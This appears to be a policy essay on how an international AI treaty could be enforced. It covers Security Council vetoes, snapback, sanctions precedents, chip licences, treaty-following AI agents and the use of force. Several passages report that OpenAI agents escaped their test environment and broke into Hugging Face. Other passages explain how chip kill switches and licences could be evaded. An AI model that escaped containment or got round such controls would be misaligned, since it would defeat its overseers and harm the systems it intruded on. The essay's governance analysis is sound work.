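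The American delegate, Jennifer Locetta, said the proposed UN experts would have exposed prohibited cooperation between Iran and its partners. Russia's delegate, Vassily Nebenzia, replied that the snapback was illegal and so could not provide a legal basis for a panel. AP's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts* (2026) reports both statements, along with a French suggestion that a group of willing states could do the monitoring instead. Eleven governments had set up such a group for North Korea in 2024, after the panel for that country ended. By 1 October the United States was pushing for a new multilateral body on Iran, according to Massoud's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026).

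*UK Says UN Sanctions on Iran Remain in Force* (2026) reports that the British ambassador told the General Assembly the same day that the sanctions "remain fully in force" and bind every UN member. She conceded that losing the panel would make the Council's job harder. The snapback had kept a veto from blocking the return of the sanctions, but it did not protect the panel from a veto. A monitoring group outside the UN could fill part of the gap, but Russia and China could more easily dismiss its reports as the work of Iran's opponents.

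### What an AI snapback would need

Resolution 2231 could restore sanctions on Iran because the Council had adopted them years before. The United States and China are under no UN chip embargo, so a similar snapback for an AI treaty would require the Council to adopt one in advance and suspend it for every state that complied. Both countries would have to vote for an embargo that could be applied to them. A snapback that covered only other states would be easier to negotiate, and it would still prevent either country from using its veto to protect a friendly government.

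If the snapback did cover the two leading powers, it could be too easy to use. Under the rules used for Iran, the United States could notify the Security Council that it believed China had broken the compute limit, veto the resolution that would keep the embargo suspended, and so put China under sanctions without producing any evidence. China could do the same to the United States. It would be safer to require that each notification include a certificate from the head of the treaty's technical staff confirming, for instance, that the accused state had shut inspectors out.

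Such a certificate would also leave less to argue about afterwards. The treaty would still have to state whether a country that has withdrawn can trigger the snapback, as the United States tried to do in 2020, and whether a country's own breaches disqualify it from doing so, as Iran argued in 2025.

Thirty days is a long wait for AI, because the cluster of ten thousand chips that passes 10^25 operations in 29 days would finish its run a day before the sanctions began. The parties could instead agree to halt chip deliveries and cloud access as soon as a valid notification arrives, then use the month to decide whether to resume them. A wrongly accused state would lose a month of supplies, so this approach also depends on a reliable certificate.

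An expiry date can push states to use the snapback before talks have finished. The E3 had to act before 18 October 2025 or lose the snapback, and they let it take effect while Iran was still negotiating with the inspectors. An AI treaty could let the parties extend the deadline while talks continue, but extending a Security Council snapback would need a resolution, which any permanent member could veto. A snapback with no expiry date would be simpler, though Russia and China might not have accepted that for Iran.

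Monitoring should not depend on a yearly vote in the Security Council. The AI treaty body could keep its own permanent staff for tracing chips, with authority that lasts as long as any sanctions. Sanctions on advanced chips should be easier to monitor than a ban on missile parts, because few companies make the chips and each could report its buyers to the treaty body. Chinese chipmakers' sales would be the hardest to trace if China took the same position on an AI embargo as it has on Iran.

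## The veto and the credibility of the threat

Unlike Iran, a state that broke an AI treaty would probably have no suspended UN sanctions against it, so the Security Council would have to adopt new ones. A government considering cheating would therefore want to know how each of the five permanent members was likely to vote.

### Whom the veto protects

A permanent member of the Security Council can veto enforcement measures against itself. On 25 February 2022, the day after Russia invaded Ukraine, eleven Council members voted for a draft resolution requiring Russia to withdraw, and Russia vetoed it. The Council has never imposed sanctions on a permanent member. The United States and China could likewise veto measures to enforce an AI treaty against them.

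A permanent member can also use its veto to protect an ally. In September 2025 the United States vetoed a draft resolution demanding a ceasefire in Gaza that all fourteen other members supported. It has vetoed dozens of drafts critical of Israel. AI would give governments further reasons to protect their partners, because companies from one country often run data centres in another. American firms are building very large data centres in the United Arab Emirates. If one of these hosted a forbidden training run, the United States would have both a partner and its own companies to defend. China might likewise want to protect South-East Asian data centres where Chinese companies rent chips.

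Finally, a permanent member may care little about the accused state but object to the precedent. In 2008 Russia and China vetoed sanctions on Zimbabwe over a violent election, which they regarded as a domestic matter. In December 2021 Russia vetoed a resolution on climate change and security because it objected to the Council treating climate change as a general security problem. Twelve members had supported the resolution, and it accused no state of wrongdoing. Sanctions over a training run, even in a country with no powerful allies, would likewise establish that the Council may decide how much computation a state can use.

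The voting record understates the veto's effect. Diplomats seldom spend weeks on a draft resolution they expect to be vetoed. They weaken it or drop it instead, so no veto is recorded.

### Why the accused can vote on its own punishment

Article 27(3) of the UN Charter requires a Security Council member that is party to a dispute to abstain from voting, but only on decisions under Chapter VI and under Article 52(3), which concerns settling local disputes through regional organisations. The member can still vote on sanctions under Chapter VII.

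The UN's founders deliberately exempted enforcement decisions under Chapter VII from the rule that parties to a dispute must abstain. When the great powers drew up plans for the UN in 1944, Britain wanted parties to a dispute to abstain from every vote on it, while the Soviet Union wanted to keep its veto in all cases. Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin accepted a compromise at Yalta in February 1945. A great power would have to abstain when the Council voted on recommending a settlement to its own dispute, but could veto enforcement against itself. They thought that enforcing a decision against a great power could mean another world war, and none of their countries would have joined an organisation that could order enforcement against it.

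Smaller states objected to the veto at the 1945 San Francisco conference. Australia proposed removing it from the peaceful settlement of disputes, but the proposal lost by 20 votes to 10, with 15 abstentions. An amendment would be even harder to pass today, because Article 108 requires all five permanent members to ratify it.

The Chapter VI abstention rule could still be of some use to an AI treaty. Suppose the United States accuses China of a secret training run, and another member proposes a resolution recommending that China admit inspectors. If the case counts as a dispute, both countries must abstain, and the resolution passes if at least nine of the other thirteen members vote for it and neither Russia, France nor the United Kingdom vetoes it. China could not block the resolution alone, although the recommendation would not be binding.

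In practice, Council members avoid the abstention rule by calling a case a "situation" rather than a dispute. Lawyers usually cite 1960 as the last clear example of a state following the rule, when Argentina did not vote on its own complaint that Israel had abducted the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann from Buenos Aires. An AI treaty could state that a formal complaint by one party against another is a dispute for the purposes of Article 27. Council members outside the treaty could ignore that clause, but the United States and China would have agreed to it.

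### Syria and the promise of Chapter VII measures

In August 2013 a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in the suburbs of Damascus. The United States threatened air strikes, and Russia then persuaded Syria to give up its chemical weapons. On 27 September the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2118, which set out Syria's duties and determined that the use of chemical weapons there was a threat to international peace. In paragraph 21 the Council decided to "impose measures under Chapter VII" if Syria failed to comply or anyone in Syria used chemical weapons.

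The penalty was less automatic than it looks, because imposing the measures required another resolution, and so another vote. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, told the Council that evening that violations would have to be proved "100 per cent".

Syria shipped out its declared stock, about 1,300 tonnes, by June 2014. By then its air force had begun dropping chlorine on rebel-held towns. Chlorine has ordinary industrial uses such as water treatment, so destroying the declared weapons did not remove it. AI chips present a similar problem, since most of their uses are legitimate. The Council repeated its Chapter VII promise in March 2015, and that August it created a joint investigation with the OPCW to identify the attackers. By October 2016 the investigators had blamed Syrian forces for three chlorine attacks and the Islamic State group for one mustard gas attack.

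France, the United Kingdom and the United States then asked the Council to keep its promise. Their draft resolution of 28 February 2017 would have frozen the assets of 11 Syrian commanders and officials and 10 organisations, and banned the sale of helicopters to the Syrian government. Nine members voted in favour, the minimum needed to pass a resolution, but Russia and China vetoed it. Bolivia also voted against, and Egypt, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan abstained. China said the investigations were still under way. Russia considered the evidence weak, and President Vladimir Putin argued that sanctions would damage the peace talks in Geneva.

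The investigators had worked largely without visiting the sites, so it was reasonable to question their evidence. But Russia's later votes make it hard to believe that the evidence was its main objection. On 4 April 2017, five weeks after the veto, a sarin attack killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. On 24 October, two days before the investigators were due to report on the attack, Russia vetoed the renewal of their mandate. The investigators blamed Syria, and in November Russia blocked two more attempts to extend their work.

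Sanctions on 21 names might not have prevented the Khan Shaykhun attack, but by then Syria had seen the Council fail to carry out a threat that all fifteen members had approved. In 2013 it was the American threat that produced results, and no other state could veto it.

The Council made a similar promise in Resolution 2397 of December 2017, when it decided to restrict North Korea's oil imports further if the country launched another intercontinental missile. North Korea launched one in March 2022. That May, thirteen members voted for a draft that would have cut the annual limit on refined oil from 500,000 barrels to 375,000, but Russia and China vetoed it. A promise like this in an AI resolution would be worth little without a snapback.

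### How North Korea's monitors lost their mandate

Russia voted for every round of sanctions on North Korea from 2006 to 2017. For fourteen years it also agreed to renew the panel of experts that investigated breaches, but on 28 March 2024 it vetoed the renewal. Thirteen members voted in favour and China abstained. Russia had offered to keep the panel if the Council put a time limit on the sanctions, but the United States and its allies refused. The panel closed at the end of April.

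Russia's interests had changed. North Korea was supplying it with shells and missiles for the war in Ukraine, in breach of sanctions that Russia had helped to write. In one of their last reports, the experts concluded from debris that a missile that hit the Ukrainian city of Kharkiv in January 2024 was North Korean.

The sanctions on North Korea remain legally binding because they have no expiry date and the United States could veto any resolution to lift them. But the UN lost its official investigators for North Korea, as it did for Iran after the veto of September 2026. The eleven governments that took over monitoring North Korea can publish what their intelligence services find, but they don't speak for the UN.

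A state that appears to have no protector on the Security Council can still acquire one. North Korea had none in 2017 and acquired one by selling something that a permanent member needed. A small state with an illegally trained model could do the same by offering a permanent member a copy, and a more powerful model would make the offer more attractive.

### Blocking without a public vote

The sanctions committees work by consensus, and members usually block decisions behind closed doors. China repeatedly blocked proposals to list Masood Azhar, the leader of a Pakistani militant group, for about ten years before allowing the listing in 2019.

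The committee on North Korea handled a case similar to enforcing a compute threshold. In 2018 and again in 2019, the United States gave the committee evidence of tankers transferring oil at sea. It asked the committee to declare that North Korea had exceeded its annual limit on refined oil and to stop further deliveries. Russia and China put the requests on hold and asked for more information. Deliveries could legally continue, even though the limit was numerical and the evidence included photographs of the ships.

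The delay would matter even more with AI chips, because a smuggler can register a new front company in days. A committee that took three months to list each one would always be behind. The Council could reverse the rule when it creates the committee, so that a name proposed by the treaty's technical staff goes on the list unless nine members object. Permanent members would have to accept this before they knew which companies the staff would name.

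### What the permanent members say about AI

On 23 September 2026 the Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). France, which held the presidency, argued that AI was the Council's business because it makes expertise in cyber, biological and chemical attacks easier to obtain. In July, AI agents that the American company OpenAI was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source models.

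Four outside experts spoke. Yoshua Bengio, the AI scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, said the companies building the most powerful systems admitted to catastrophic risks but offered "no convincing technical solutions" (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for common standards for measuring what models can do. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed both narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and systems that let states verify each other's commitments. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face wanted companies to share full records of their agents' actions.

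These proposals, as described in Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), would make violations easier to detect, but they include no penalty for a state that commits one.

The United States rejected international controls. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that worries about AI were no reason to "constrain it with new global governance structure", according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). He warned that even dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the official American text quoted by the Center on International Cooperation. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) notes that President Trump had rejected any international scheme to govern AI the day before.

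This is settled policy. In February, the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) announced "the rejection of global governance for the pursuit of real AI sovereignty". The administration still makes exceptions for specific dangers. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026) reports that the administration discusses joint responses to some national security threats with allies. By October, the administration had also reached what the Center on International Cooperation calls a narrow deal with China on AI incidents.

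China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for shared governance of AI. He described it as "a shared asset for all humanity" and wanted technology companies to submit to public oversight, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). His *Opening Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong* (2025) summarises Chinese policy as governance discussed and promoted by all, with benefits for all.

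On 24 November 2026 Fu told the Council that the UN should be the main channel for governing technology. He also opposed "overstretching the concept of national security" and "erecting technological barriers", according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026). A chip embargo, the most obvious sanction for breaking an AI treaty, is such a barrier. China's position is friendlier to a treaty than the American one, but Fu was asking mainly for equal access to technology and did not commit China to punishing anyone.

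The other three permanent members were also divided. France wanted states to write common rules within the UN. Russia's deputy ambassador said each state should decide its own controls and that any dialogue had to rest on consensus among governments (Shang and Tan, 2026, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*). Russia had already warned the Council against Western-led rules in December 2024 (United Nations, *Security Council Debates Use of Artificial Intelligence in Conflicts*). The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, promised to seek a single set of global standards, but through the G20, which the United Kingdom will chair in 2027.

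The Center on International Cooperation's *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict* concludes that the permanent members lack the consensus to create even a dedicated Council body on AI. It adds that the Council has barely worked out when AI would count as a threat to the peace under Article 39.

These speeches are better evidence that an AI treaty is far off than that its enforcement would fail. An American government that had signed such a treaty would have dropped Kratsios's objection to global governance, but it would still have a reason to protect its own companies and allies from sanctions.

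### When a threat deters

A state that weighs costs and benefits will keep to the treaty only if:

gain from cheating < chance of detection × chance that punishment follows × cost of punishment

Suppose a secret training run is worth 100 to a state, in whatever units its leaders use. Inspectors have a 0.8 chance of detecting it, and full UN sanctions would cost the state 500. If sanctions always followed detection, the expected cost would be 0.8 × 500 = 400, and cheating would be foolish. To find how likely punishment has to be, divide the gain by that figure:

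100 ÷ (0.8 × 500) = 0.25

A state loses on average by cheating if the chance of punishment after detection is above 0.25. If an ally's veto in the Security Council reduces that chance to 0.1, the expected loss from punishment is 40 against a gain of 100, so the state comes out 60 ahead on average.

Better inspections can't restore deterrence, because with a 0.1 chance of punishment, even certain detection would raise the expected cost only to 50. Harsher sanctions could in theory, but they would have to cost the state more than 1,250, and members would probably be more reluctant to impose them. If the accused is a permanent member that is sure to veto, Council sanctions of any size have no deterrent effect, because they have no chance of being imposed.

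The nuclear record gives a rough idea of how likely a referral is to lead to sanctions. Of the four uncooperative states that the IAEA has reported to the Council, only Iran was sanctioned because of the referral. That one-in-four rate happens to match the threshold in the example, but four cases are far too few for an estimate.

Leaders also have to guess the odds, which the formula treats as known, and their patrons can surprise them. Iran might have expected Russia and China to block sanctions in 2006, yet both voted for them. A permanent member that wants its allies to comply has a reason to keep its intentions vague, because promising protection in advance makes cheating more likely.

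### The Council's pace and the length of a training run

The Council can act within days when the permanent members agree. It imposed a full trade embargo on Iraq on 6 August 1990, four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait. When the permanent members disagree, the Council takes months or years to act. The last column of the table shows how many training runs of 10^25 operations a cluster of ten thousand chips could finish in the time the Council took, at 29 days per run.

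| Case | Period | Days | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1990 | Invasion of Kuwait to embargo | 4 | 0 |
| North Korea, 2006 | First nuclear test to sanctions | 5 | 0 |
| Iran, 2006 | Referral to sanctions | 322 | 11 |
| Syria, 2014–2017 | First chlorine attack later attributed to Syria, to the vetoed sanctions | 1,044 | 36 |
| North Korea, 1993–2006 | First referral to nuclear sanctions | 4,944 | 170 |

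The Council's fast responses followed an invasion and a nuclear explosion, so its response to a forbidden training run would probably be more like the slow cases. A cluster of 100,000 chips would need only about three days per run, so even the Council's fastest response would come too late to interrupt one.

AI agents also act quickly once they are running. According to Stanciuc, Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the intruding agents over five days, or roughly one every 25 seconds. The Stimson Center, commenting on an earlier Council debate, said that such technologies "evolve faster than diplomatic consensus can form".

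Delay weakens deterrence because leaders care less about distant penalties. If each year of delay reduces the weight they give to a penalty by a fifth, sanctions that impose a loss of 500 after three years deter only as much as an immediate loss of 256. The chance of punishment needed to deter cheating then rises from 0.25 to 0.49.

Late sanctions also may not undo the violation. A state that breaks a nuclear agreement can ship its enriched uranium abroad and dismantle its centrifuges while inspectors watch. A state can also delete an AI model, but inspectors can't prove that no copy survives, and the state's engineers would remember what they had learned. If the state had already used the model to design better chips or find weaknesses in foreign computer networks, deleting it would not remove those advantages. A large enough lead might protect the state from sanctions, because other governments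 would be afraid to impose them.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to the Council, because a violation starts long before the training run. A state has to obtain the chips, build the data centre and connect it to a power supply, and inspectors may notice any of these steps. But this preparation is getting shorter too. In 2024 the American company xAI built a data centre with 100,000 chips in Memphis in 122 days, little more than a third of the time between Iran's referral and its first sanctions.

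### What referral can do despite the veto

The strongest argument for referring a case that the Council may never act on is that other governments can act on it themselves, and a veto cannot stop them. In January 2017, before the Council voted on the Syria draft, the US Treasury imposed sanctions on 18 senior Syrian officials and cited the findings of the joint investigation. In March, three weeks after Russia vetoed the draft, the European Union imposed sanctions on four senior officers over chemical attacks.

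The deterrence formula can include this effect. Suppose other governments could impose sanctions that would cost the violator 200, less than half as much as UN sanctions. Without an official case they have a 0.3 chance of agreeing to do so. An inspectors' report and a referral raise that to 0.6. The chance of Council sanctions stays at 0.1:

expected cost without referral = 0.8 × (0.1 × 500 + 0.3 × 200) = 88

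expected cost with referral = 0.8 × (0.1 × 500 + 0.6 × 200) = 136

A country that gains 100 from cheating comes out ahead in the first case but not in the second, even though the Council is equally unlikely to act in both. For a permanent member that would veto any UN sanctions, the second figure falls to 96, so cheating again brings a small net gain. The example probably overstates the penalty, since few countries could do much economic harm to the United States or China.

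Referral also isolates a violator by forcing its protector to defend it in public. That has some value, because a permanent member has to explain its veto to governments whose support it wants on other matters. But embarrassment evidently did not stop Russia from repeatedly using its veto to protect Syria, often with only Bolivia voting alongside it.

The Council can use its full legal powers against a state that no permanent member protects. Few such states currently matter for AI, because many of the countries that host large data centres, other than the two leading powers, are American allies. More would matter if better algorithms made dangerous models cheaper to train. Referral would then be useful mainly for keeping smaller countries from doing what the two leading powers had agreed to give up, and those countries would have good reason to call the arrangement unfair.

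Defenders of the veto also argue that it keeps the great powers in the UN, which no permanent member has ever left. The UN's predecessor, the League of Nations, did not count the votes of the parties when it ruled on a dispute. In February 1933 its Assembly voted 42 to 1 to approve a report that rejected Japan's claims in Manchuria. Japan cast the only vote against, which did not count. It then left the League and stayed in Manchuria. Italy left in 1937, after the League had imposed sanctions over its invasion of Ethiopia.

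The argument is persuasive about membership, because the United States or China would probably leave an AI treaty that could order sanctions on it without its consent, and a limit that either country ignored would achieve little. The argument is less persuasive as a defence of how permanent members use the veto. Blocking military action against a nuclear power may prevent a war, but Russia also used its veto to close a panel of eight experts on North Korea, which posed no such risk.

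Permanent members could keep the veto and promise to use it less. In 2015 France and Mexico proposed that permanent members refrain from vetoes in cases of mass atrocities, and more than a hundred states, including France and the United Kingdom, have signed a similar code of conduct. Signing required little change from France and the United Kingdom, since neither has cast a veto since 1989. China, Russia and the United States have not signed.

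An AI treaty could include a narrower pledge that parties on the Council will not veto sanctions when the head of the technical staff has certified that a state shut inspectors out. The United States and China might accept it for cases against other countries. A veto that broke the pledge would still defeat the resolution under the Charter, but it would also violate the treaty, and the other parties could respond to that violation without going through the Council.

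## Acting without the Security Council

A veto stops the Security Council from acting, but governments can still enforce an AI treaty. They can impose their own sanctions, turn to the General Assembly, monitor the violator themselves, rely on controls they built into chips or software beforehand, or use force.

| Route | What it can do | Who can stop it | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly | Recommend sanctions and sometimes force | More than a third of the states voting | Recommended an embargo on China in 1951 |
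| Monitoring by a group of states | Publish evidence | Nobody outside the group | Three reports on North Korea since 2024 |
| Chip licences and shut-off devices | Disable hardware | A state that refuses to install them or defeats them | No treaty uses them |
| Treaty-following AI | Refuse orders that break the treaty | A state that uses other software or people | Still a proposal |
| Protective actions | Sabotage or destroy hardware | A target that can retaliate | Similar strikes on Iraq, Syria and Iran had mixed results |

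### What the General Assembly can recommend

The UN General Assembly's *Uniting for peace* resolution of November 1950 lets the Assembly recommend "collective measures" to UN members when disagreement among the Council's permanent members keeps it from dealing with an apparent threat to the peace, breach of the peace or act of aggression. Nine Council members, or a majority of all UN members, can call an emergency session at 24 hours' notice. The Council treats its vote to call a session as procedural, so no member can veto it. A recommendation needs two-thirds of the votes cast in the Assembly.

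The General Assembly's Uniting for Peace resolution mentions armed force only for a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. A forbidden training run would probably be a threat to the peace at most, so under this wording the Assembly could recommend a chip embargo but not an air strike. No state would have to follow the recommendation.

The nearest precedent for such an embargo dates from May 1951, when Chinese troops were fighting UN forces in Korea. The General Assembly recommended that all states stop sending China arms, oil and other strategic goods. The vote was 47 to 0 because the Soviet bloc refused to take part. The United States and its allies applied the embargo, but the Soviet Union kept supplying China, and the war lasted two more years.

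When Britain, France and Israel attacked Egypt in 1956, Britain and France vetoed a Security Council resolution, so the General Assembly met in emergency session, called for a ceasefire and created a peacekeeping force. British and French troops left within two months, largely because the United States refused to support the falling pound. The Assembly also told the Soviet Union to leave Hungary that November, but no state had similar leverage over the Soviet Union, and its troops stayed. In March 2022, 141 states voted in the Assembly to demand that Russia leave Ukraine, with only 5 against, but Russia kept fighting. An Assembly vote against the United States or China over AI would probably fail too, since few states could put much pressure on either.

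The Assembly now also debates every veto. It adopted Resolution 76/262 in April 2022 out of frustration over vetoes on Ukraine and on aid to Syria, according to the legal website Just Security. The Assembly must meet within ten working days of a veto, unless an emergency session is already dealing with the case. The first debate took place on 8 June 2022, according to Arrocha Olabuenaga's *Introductory Note to G.A. Res. 76/262*. It concerned the Russian and Chinese veto of tighter oil limits on North Korea, and the limits remained blocked afterward.

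The United Nations' *General Assembly Delegates Demand Overhaul of Security Council Veto* reports that delegates later counted 17 such meetings after 17 vetoes. The debates have not made vetoes rarer. In 2025 the Assembly's president, Philémon Yang, said that vetoes had kept getting more frequent since 2022, the United Nations reported, though the wars of those years may explain the increase. A United Nations University table shows that a veto on 7 April 2026 led to a debate on 16 April. That is quick by UN standards, but in nine days a cluster of ten thousand chips can perform about 3 × 10^24 operations, three times the limit in the draft AI treaties.

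The Assembly can also ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion, for example on whether a training limit covers a model's later refinement. No state can veto the request. The court took almost 28 months to answer the Assembly's 2023 question about climate change, so an opinion would help with future cases more than with the one that prompted it.

### Monitoring without a UN mandate

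Eleven governments formed the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team in October 2024 to take over from the UN's North Korea panel, and the team's steering committee first met in Washington the following February, according to 38 North's *The New Face of North Korean Sanctions Monitoring* (2025). The members are the G7 countries (the United States, Japan, Germany, the United Kingdom, France, Italy and Canada), South Korea, Australia, New Zealand and the Netherlands. Russia can't close the team because it doesn't need yearly renewal from the Security Council, but the team can't order a search or add a company to the UN's sanctions list.

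The MSMT's first two reports covered North Korea's military cooperation with Russia and its hackers and remote IT workers, according to Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). The third, *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), concerns North Koreans who work abroad and give most of their wages to the state. The Security Council had ordered every country to send such workers home by 2019. The team estimated that between 35,600 and 101,280 were still working in at least 17 countries, mostly in China, and had earned North Korea $450 million to $800 million in 2025. Russia had disguised some of them as students.

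The highest estimate of the number of workers is almost three times the lowest. The team had to rely on public sources and its members' own information, and a similar team for AI might be just as unsure how many chips a country was hiding. The sanctions team's procedure was fairer than a government simply accusing a rival, because the team notified 35 countries before publication and included their replies when these contained substantial new information.

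In October 2026 the United States, Australia and the European Union imposed new sanctions to disrupt North Korea's weapons funding. Eleven governments and the EU welcomed the sanctions in a joint statement that drew on findings by the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) (The Korea Herald, 2026, *S. Korea, US, partners reaffirm N. Korea denuclearization goal, back sanctions enforcement*). North Korea called the statement a "strategic failure" (The Korea Times, 2026, *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'*). It had already dismissed the team as a "ghost group" (Hou, 2026, *North Korea denounces MSMT as ‘ghost group’ over its overseas labor findings*).

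North Korea would presumably reject any monitor. But according to Security Council Report, some Council members also seem to give the team less weight than they would give a body the Council had appointed. Security Council Report suggests that the team admit more countries and explain how it works. The UN panel had Russian and Chinese experts, whereas the new team's eleven members are the United States and its partners.

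A team like this could trace AI chips better than it can count labourers, because American, Dutch, Japanese and South Korean companies supply much of what chipmakers need and could share their sales records. Those records would help the team investigate China or a smaller state. But if the United States were the suspect, the other ten governments would have to investigate the ally that provides much of their intelligence.

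### Chips that need permission to run

Governments could also agree on controls before anyone breaks the treaty. One option is the chip licences that Scher and colleagues mention. A hardware lock in each new chip would check for valid digital signatures, codes that only the holders of secret keys can produce. Several governments would hold keys, and the signatures would expire after a fixed time. If a state threw out inspectors, the other governments could stop signing, and that state's chips would shut down without a vote on sanctions.

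The length of a licence affects how much computing a state could do after expelling inspectors. With a 30-day licence, a state that expelled them the day after a renewal could still complete a run of 10^25 operations on ten thousand chips. A one-day licence would limit the same cluster to about 3.5 × 10^23 operations, but 100,000 chips would pass 10^24 in seven hours. Short licences also make mistakes more harmful, since a failed network connection could shut down a hospital's AI service along with everything else running on the chips.

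The number of signatures required also matters. If both the United States and China had to sign, either could turn off the other's new chips by refusing. If any three of five governments were enough, no single rival could do that, but the accused state could keep its chips running by signing for itself and persuading two others to sign, which is close to bringing back a vote.

If the mutual kill switches for American and Chinese clusters relied on a remote command, a state could defeat them by disconnecting its cluster before the command arrived. A chip with an expiring licence would stop when the licence ran out, even if disconnected, so licences are the better design against a state that has prepared to cheat.

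Neither device can be relied on yet. Scher and colleagues expect current remote monitoring technology to contain security flaws that chip owners could exploit. Until it improves, they propose keeping inspectors on site or switching the chips off. Owners could also decline to install the software updates that a new control needs. A government with skilled engineers can study its chips for years, and once it finds a way around the lock, it can use that method on every chip of the same design.

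Getting governments to accept the locks may be harder than building them. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in its H20 chip, which the company had designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia answered publicly that its chips had no kill switches and should not have any. China could also leave the locks out of the chips it makes itself.

Scher and colleagues also describe a much simpler control, which is to connect chips with slow network cables. With the algorithms of 2025, training requires chips to exchange data much faster than running a finished model does, so slow cables would largely limit a cluster to running existing models. Inspectors can check cables without seeing company secrets. A state that expelled the inspectors could fit faster cables, but that would take time, and the treaty body would know that something was wrong. The parties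 could also put important data centres in third countries, which could seize the equipment if its owner left the treaty.

### AI agents that refuse to break the treaty

*Treaty-Following AI*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes that governments use AI agents that generally obey them but refuse any action that would violate a designated treaty. Such an agent would refuse to start a forbidden training run or falsify a chip declaration, even if officials told it to. The refusal would prevent the violation, so there would be nothing to refer to the Security Council. According to the paper, such agents might also ease the conflict between intrusive monitoring and state secrecy, a conflict that makes AI agreements hard to negotiate.

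The agent would have to decide what the treaty means. If the text left open whether refinement counts towards the training limit, an American agent might count it and refuse to start a run that a Chinese agent would allow, or the reverse. *Treaty-Following AI* discusses two ways to handle such questions. Agents could apply the Vienna Convention's rules, under which a treaty's words take their ordinary meaning in the light of its purpose. Or the parties could write special rules of interpretation and set up a tribunal. A tribunal looks more promising, because a government could otherwise train its agent on its own lawyers' opinions. But the tribunal would have to rule within days, and someone would have to check that each government had updated its agents to follow the ruling.

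A government could also show inspectors an obedient agent and give the forbidden work to another model, or to people. The paper covers only agents that states deploy and leaves private companies' agents for later. Developers also cannot yet be sure that agents will keep to simple limits. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents escaped their test environment. The proposal would become more useful if AI agents took over most of the work of building AI, because a secret project would then need unrestricted agents, which inspectors could look for.

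Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, suggests that states publicly agree that anyone who gains by breaking an AI agreement should receive a punishment that outweighs the gain. The agreement would also include instructions for a future superintelligence on how to remedy the violation that created it. This might deter leaders who expected the system to share human values without being loyal to its builder, but it would not deter leaders who expected it to obey them.

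### Article XII and the use of force

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty goes furthest. Under Article XII, a party may take protective actions without the Executive Council's permission when it has credible evidence that a state or other actor is building superintelligence in violation of the treaty, or is about to. Force must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, but in an emergency a state may act without first trying sanctions or appealing to the Security Council.

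The article also requires the attacker to publish the attack's purpose, its targets and the conditions for stopping, though the attacker may delay publication for security reasons. The attacker may not annex territory, seize resources or overthrow a government. It must stop once the coalition certifies that the dangerous work has ended, inspectors verify that the chips have been given up or destroyed, or the attacker itself decides that the threat is over. The other parties promise not to retaliate for an attack that meets these requirements.

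The Executive Council reviews each attack afterwards and can penalise one that was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted. In a two-member council that decides by consensus, the United States and China would each have to agree to condemn their own strikes. Article XII of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has almost identical limits, but its council has fifteen members, decides by majority and reports to all the parties, so its review would be a more serious check.

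Scher and colleagues argue that superintelligence built anywhere would endanger everyone, so the treaty has to deter states outside it as well as parties. They argue that stating the threat of force explicitly, which other treaties usually don't do, makes the deterrent clearer and allows the treaty to limit abuse. They cite three precedents: the bombing of Iraq in 1998, the strikes on Iran in June 2025, and Stuxnet, the cyberweapon that wrecked Iranian centrifuges and was reportedly an American-Israeli operation. They set short deadlines for complaints partly because they hope states will wait for a ruling before attacking.

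*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* (*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*) predicts that few governments would test the threat, because leaders who understood that superintelligence would kill them too would not want to build it. That may be true of leaders who accept the premise, but Article XII mainly has to deter those who don't, and they would regard a strike as plain aggression.

Attacks on nuclear sites have had mixed results. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq turned to a secret enrichment programme, which inspectors uncovered ten years later. Israel's 2007 strike on a suspected Syrian reactor seems to have ended that project. After the 2025 strikes on Iran, inspectors could no longer account for its enriched uranium. Bombing a data centre would destroy scarce chips, which could set a smaller country back by years, but copies of any AI model trained there might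 survive elsewhere.

### Would such an attack be legal?

In *Pacta sunt servanda...ab AI?* (October 2026), Future of Citizenship asked how international law governs the use of force to stop rogue AI. The basic rule is Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, which bans the threat or use of force against other states. The Charter makes exceptions for action that the Security Council authorises and for self-defence under Article 51 "if an armed attack occurs". Article XII relies on self-defence, on the grounds that the speed and scale of the danger may require states to act before an attack.

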